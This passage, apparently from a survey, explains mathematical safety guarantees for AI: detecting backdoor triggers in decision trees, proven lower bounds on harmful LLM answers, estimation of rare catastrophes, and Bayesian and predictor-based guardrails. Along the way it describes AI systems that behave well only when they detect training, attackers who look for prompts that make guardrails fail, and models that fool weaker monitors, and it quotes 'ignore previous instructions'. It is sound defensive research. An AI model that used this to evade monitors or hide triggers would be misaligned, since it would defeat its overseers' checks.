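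Decision trees of polynomial size are easy to defend if every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win at least 99 per cent of the time. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender raises the alarm if this probability is 1 in 100,000 or less, which means a depth of 17 or more.

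- *False alarms.* At most 1,000 leaves are that rare, so a random input reaches one of them at most 1,000/100,000 = 1 per cent of the time.
- *Detection.* At least 99 per cent of the time, the trigger's leaf in the original tree has a probability above 10⁻⁵. Every input that reaches both this leaf and the trigger's leaf in the altered tree gets a changed answer. The probability of reaching both is at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities, and it can't exceed ε. If ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, the leaf in the altered tree must therefore have a probability below 10⁻⁵, and the defender raises the alarm.

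The check takes about as long as running the tree once. A developer who fears sabotage therefore has a reason to prefer a tree to a neural network, because a network of unrestricted form could hide a trigger from every efficient defender. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled programs in the proof, but Christiano and colleagues think trained networks could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They also point out that a real defender, unlike the one in the game, may have the training data and a record of the training.

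The result doesn't extend to jailbreaks, because the trigger in the game is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. A jailbreaker looks for an input that the unmodified monitor already gets wrong, so there is no correct original to compare the monitor with. The result also assumes that features are uniformly distributed, which real features are not. Making the monitor a decision tree would not reveal triggers in the model it guards, which is where Christiano and colleagues most want to find them. They worry about an AI system that behaves well whenever it detects that it is in training.

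Simplicity and defendability are also different properties. Any class that a computer can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable, but some artificial classes are defendable without being learnable. Researchers don't yet know whether circuits with few layers are defendable.

### Sound bounds on harmful output

For networks too large to analyse exactly, a proven bound may be enough. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a proven lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They assume that a detector decides what counts as harmful, and that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows.

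The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

p ≥ Σ Pr(y | prompt),

where the sum runs over any harmful partial answers y that don't overlap. If a model begins with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and then writes a harmful sentence with probability 0.3, this branch alone proves that p is at least 0.0003.

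The algorithm repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial answer with each of its most likely next tokens. The score combines the partial answer's probability with how closely the model's activations match those for known harmful answers. If the detector judges a new partial answer harmful, the algorithm adds that answer's probability to the total and stops exploring that branch. A poor scoring method makes the search slower and the bound weaker, but the bound is still sound.

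The table shows results for searches that used 1,000 tokens and considered the ten most likely tokens at each step. Temperature controls how random the model's output is. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence upper limit from ordinary sampling.

| Request | Model | Proven lower bound, temperature 0.2 | Proven lower bound, temperature 1 | Upper limit from sampling, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
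| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26% |
| Ingredients of the same explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% |

Sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so sampling alone could not rule out a probability of zero. The search also found an odd token, "IAA", that led to harmful answers on the rare occasions the model chose it.

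A lower bound of this kind can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. For the bomb question, the true probability could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 5 in 100. More sampling would lower the upper limit, by the same rule as for any clean test, but the limit would still be a statistical estimate. The tree could in principle also give a sound upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of all complete answers that the detector has cleared. But if each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular answer of 128 tokens has a probability of about one in a million, so the algorithm might have to check an enormous number of answers.

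The detector matters as much as the search. In the first three experiments, the detector only looked for three given words or phrases, so the bounds apply to the probability that the model mentions one of them. That probability is a poor measure of harm.

Even a tiny lower bound can matter when an attacker can retry. If the bound is 4 in 10 million, an attacker who asks the bomb question a million times has at least about a one-in-three chance of getting a "harmful" answer. But each bound applies to only one prompt, and an attacker can write another. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts, but an attacker could still choose prompts that don't follow the chosen distribution.

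### Estimating rare catastrophes from a network's structure

Researchers at the non-profit where Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors are trying to estimate rare events across a whole distribution of inputs. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the quantity of interest is

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

where M is the model and C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. This is the probability of catastrophe under D. They want to calculate it from the structure of M, C and D, because sampling is hopeless for very rare events.

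Suppose C returns 1 exactly when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If we can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas estimating the probability of catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

But this is an estimate, not a sound bound. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. An attacker would look for prompts that make the conditions occur together.

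The centre proposes training against attackers. One program adjusts D to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while another adjusts M to make them as rare as possible. A good estimate of a very small probability would show whether the second program was still making progress once sampling no longer found failures. The resulting model would be safer against attackers who resemble the optimised D, but others might find different prompts. The centre also acknowledges that a model smarter than C could fool it.

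The research rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. In it, an estimator G receives the network's weights θ, an explanation π of the network's structure, a context c and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be about as large as the network, and people need not be able to understand it. G may take only as long as running the network about 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

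average over c of (G − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(c, x)],

where the expectation and variance are over random x. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. Averaging over random contexts prevents the explanation from simply containing one precomputed answer. G must also work by deduction from the network's structure, a condition the centre has not yet defined formally.

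For example, suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its output depends only on the first ten. If the explanation includes this fact, G can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten and compute the exact average, say 0.49. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish that from 0.5. A probabilistic circuit has useful structure by design, whereas the centre hopes to find it in unrestricted networks.

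If the principle holds for every network, the Alignment Research Center expects its estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. So far it has methods that compete with sampling on simpler problems, such as estimating how much of a space satisfies several random linear inequalities. It also reports progress on random networks and on trained networks with two layers. Even if this work fully succeeded, it would provide good average estimates but no worst-case guarantee.

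### Bayesian guardrails

A guardrail can also allow for uncertainty about how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world predicts too much harm.

The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it on data to get a posterior probability. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if

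its posterior ≥ α × (the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it).

It then takes the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts for the action. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predict harm with probabilities of 1, 4 and 50 per cent. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three, and the bound is 50 per cent. With α = 0.2, it drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, and the bound falls to 4 per cent, which is too low if the third theory is true.

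Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any proposed action. This guarantee is unusually useful against an adversary because the probability 1 − δ concerns the data the guardrail happens to see, not the actions someone asks about. An agent therefore can't make the bound fail by choosing an unusual action.

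A simpler result holds for independent data from a fixed source. After enough data, it suffices to check the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

They tested the guardrails in a small game with 1,024 possible theories. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and tries to get high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion and ends the game. All the theories start out equally likely, so a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages the predicted harm over all the theories. The settings with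 a strong guarantee therefore seem to make the agent least useful.

The proof needs exact posteriors and a prior probability above zero for the true theory. These requirements are hard to meet together. A computer can calculate exact posteriors for 1,024 simple theories, or perhaps for a suitable class of probabilistic circuits, but the true theory of a world with people in it is almost certainly not among them. With a class rich enough to include it, developers would have to approximate the posteriors, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list this approximation as an open problem because an agent might learn to exploit errors in the network's risk estimates.

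### From exact posteriors to a trained predictor

A later design uses such a network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor Q that developers would train to approximate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Training would never reward Q for the effects of its answers, so that it has no reason to steer events. A guardrail uses Q to estimate the probability of a harmful event H, and withholds an answer if

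logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α, where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)).

With α = 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, because the log-odds differ by about 0.69. It would release an answer that raised the probability from 50 to 60 per cent, where the difference is about 0.41. The rule therefore allows a larger increase in the probability of harm when harm is already likely than when it is rare.

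The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would still raise the risk of H too far:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors are first grouped by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in a group. If R were 10⁻⁹ and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

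The proof takes only a few lines if C exists, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R in practice. They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause the same error in every conversation, and the true share of dangerous predictors could then be vastly larger.

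The theorem also covers only problems that arise by accident in training. The paper excludes adversarial queries, instructions that attackers hide in text, and deliberate misuse. According to the paper, the predictor should have some protection against hidden instructions, because it would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something that somebody wrote, not as a command.

Using a trained predictor also weakens the earlier guarantee. The 2024 bound covers every action, provided the posteriors are exact. The 2026 paper assumes that Q's errors become small on nearly all queries from the distribution it encounters in use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any particular predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. An attacker would search for the queries that cause this overconfidence.

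Ball and colleagues raise another objection to an earlier version of this proposal. Their theorems apply if the guardrail is much weaker than the agent, and if it is equally capable, they see no reason to use the untrusted agent at all. The 2026 design may partly answer this objection, since its predictor only forecasts and a developer may still want a separate system that acts. But a guardrail as capable as the agent would probably need a network of similar size, making it far more complex than a monitor that can be verified exactly.
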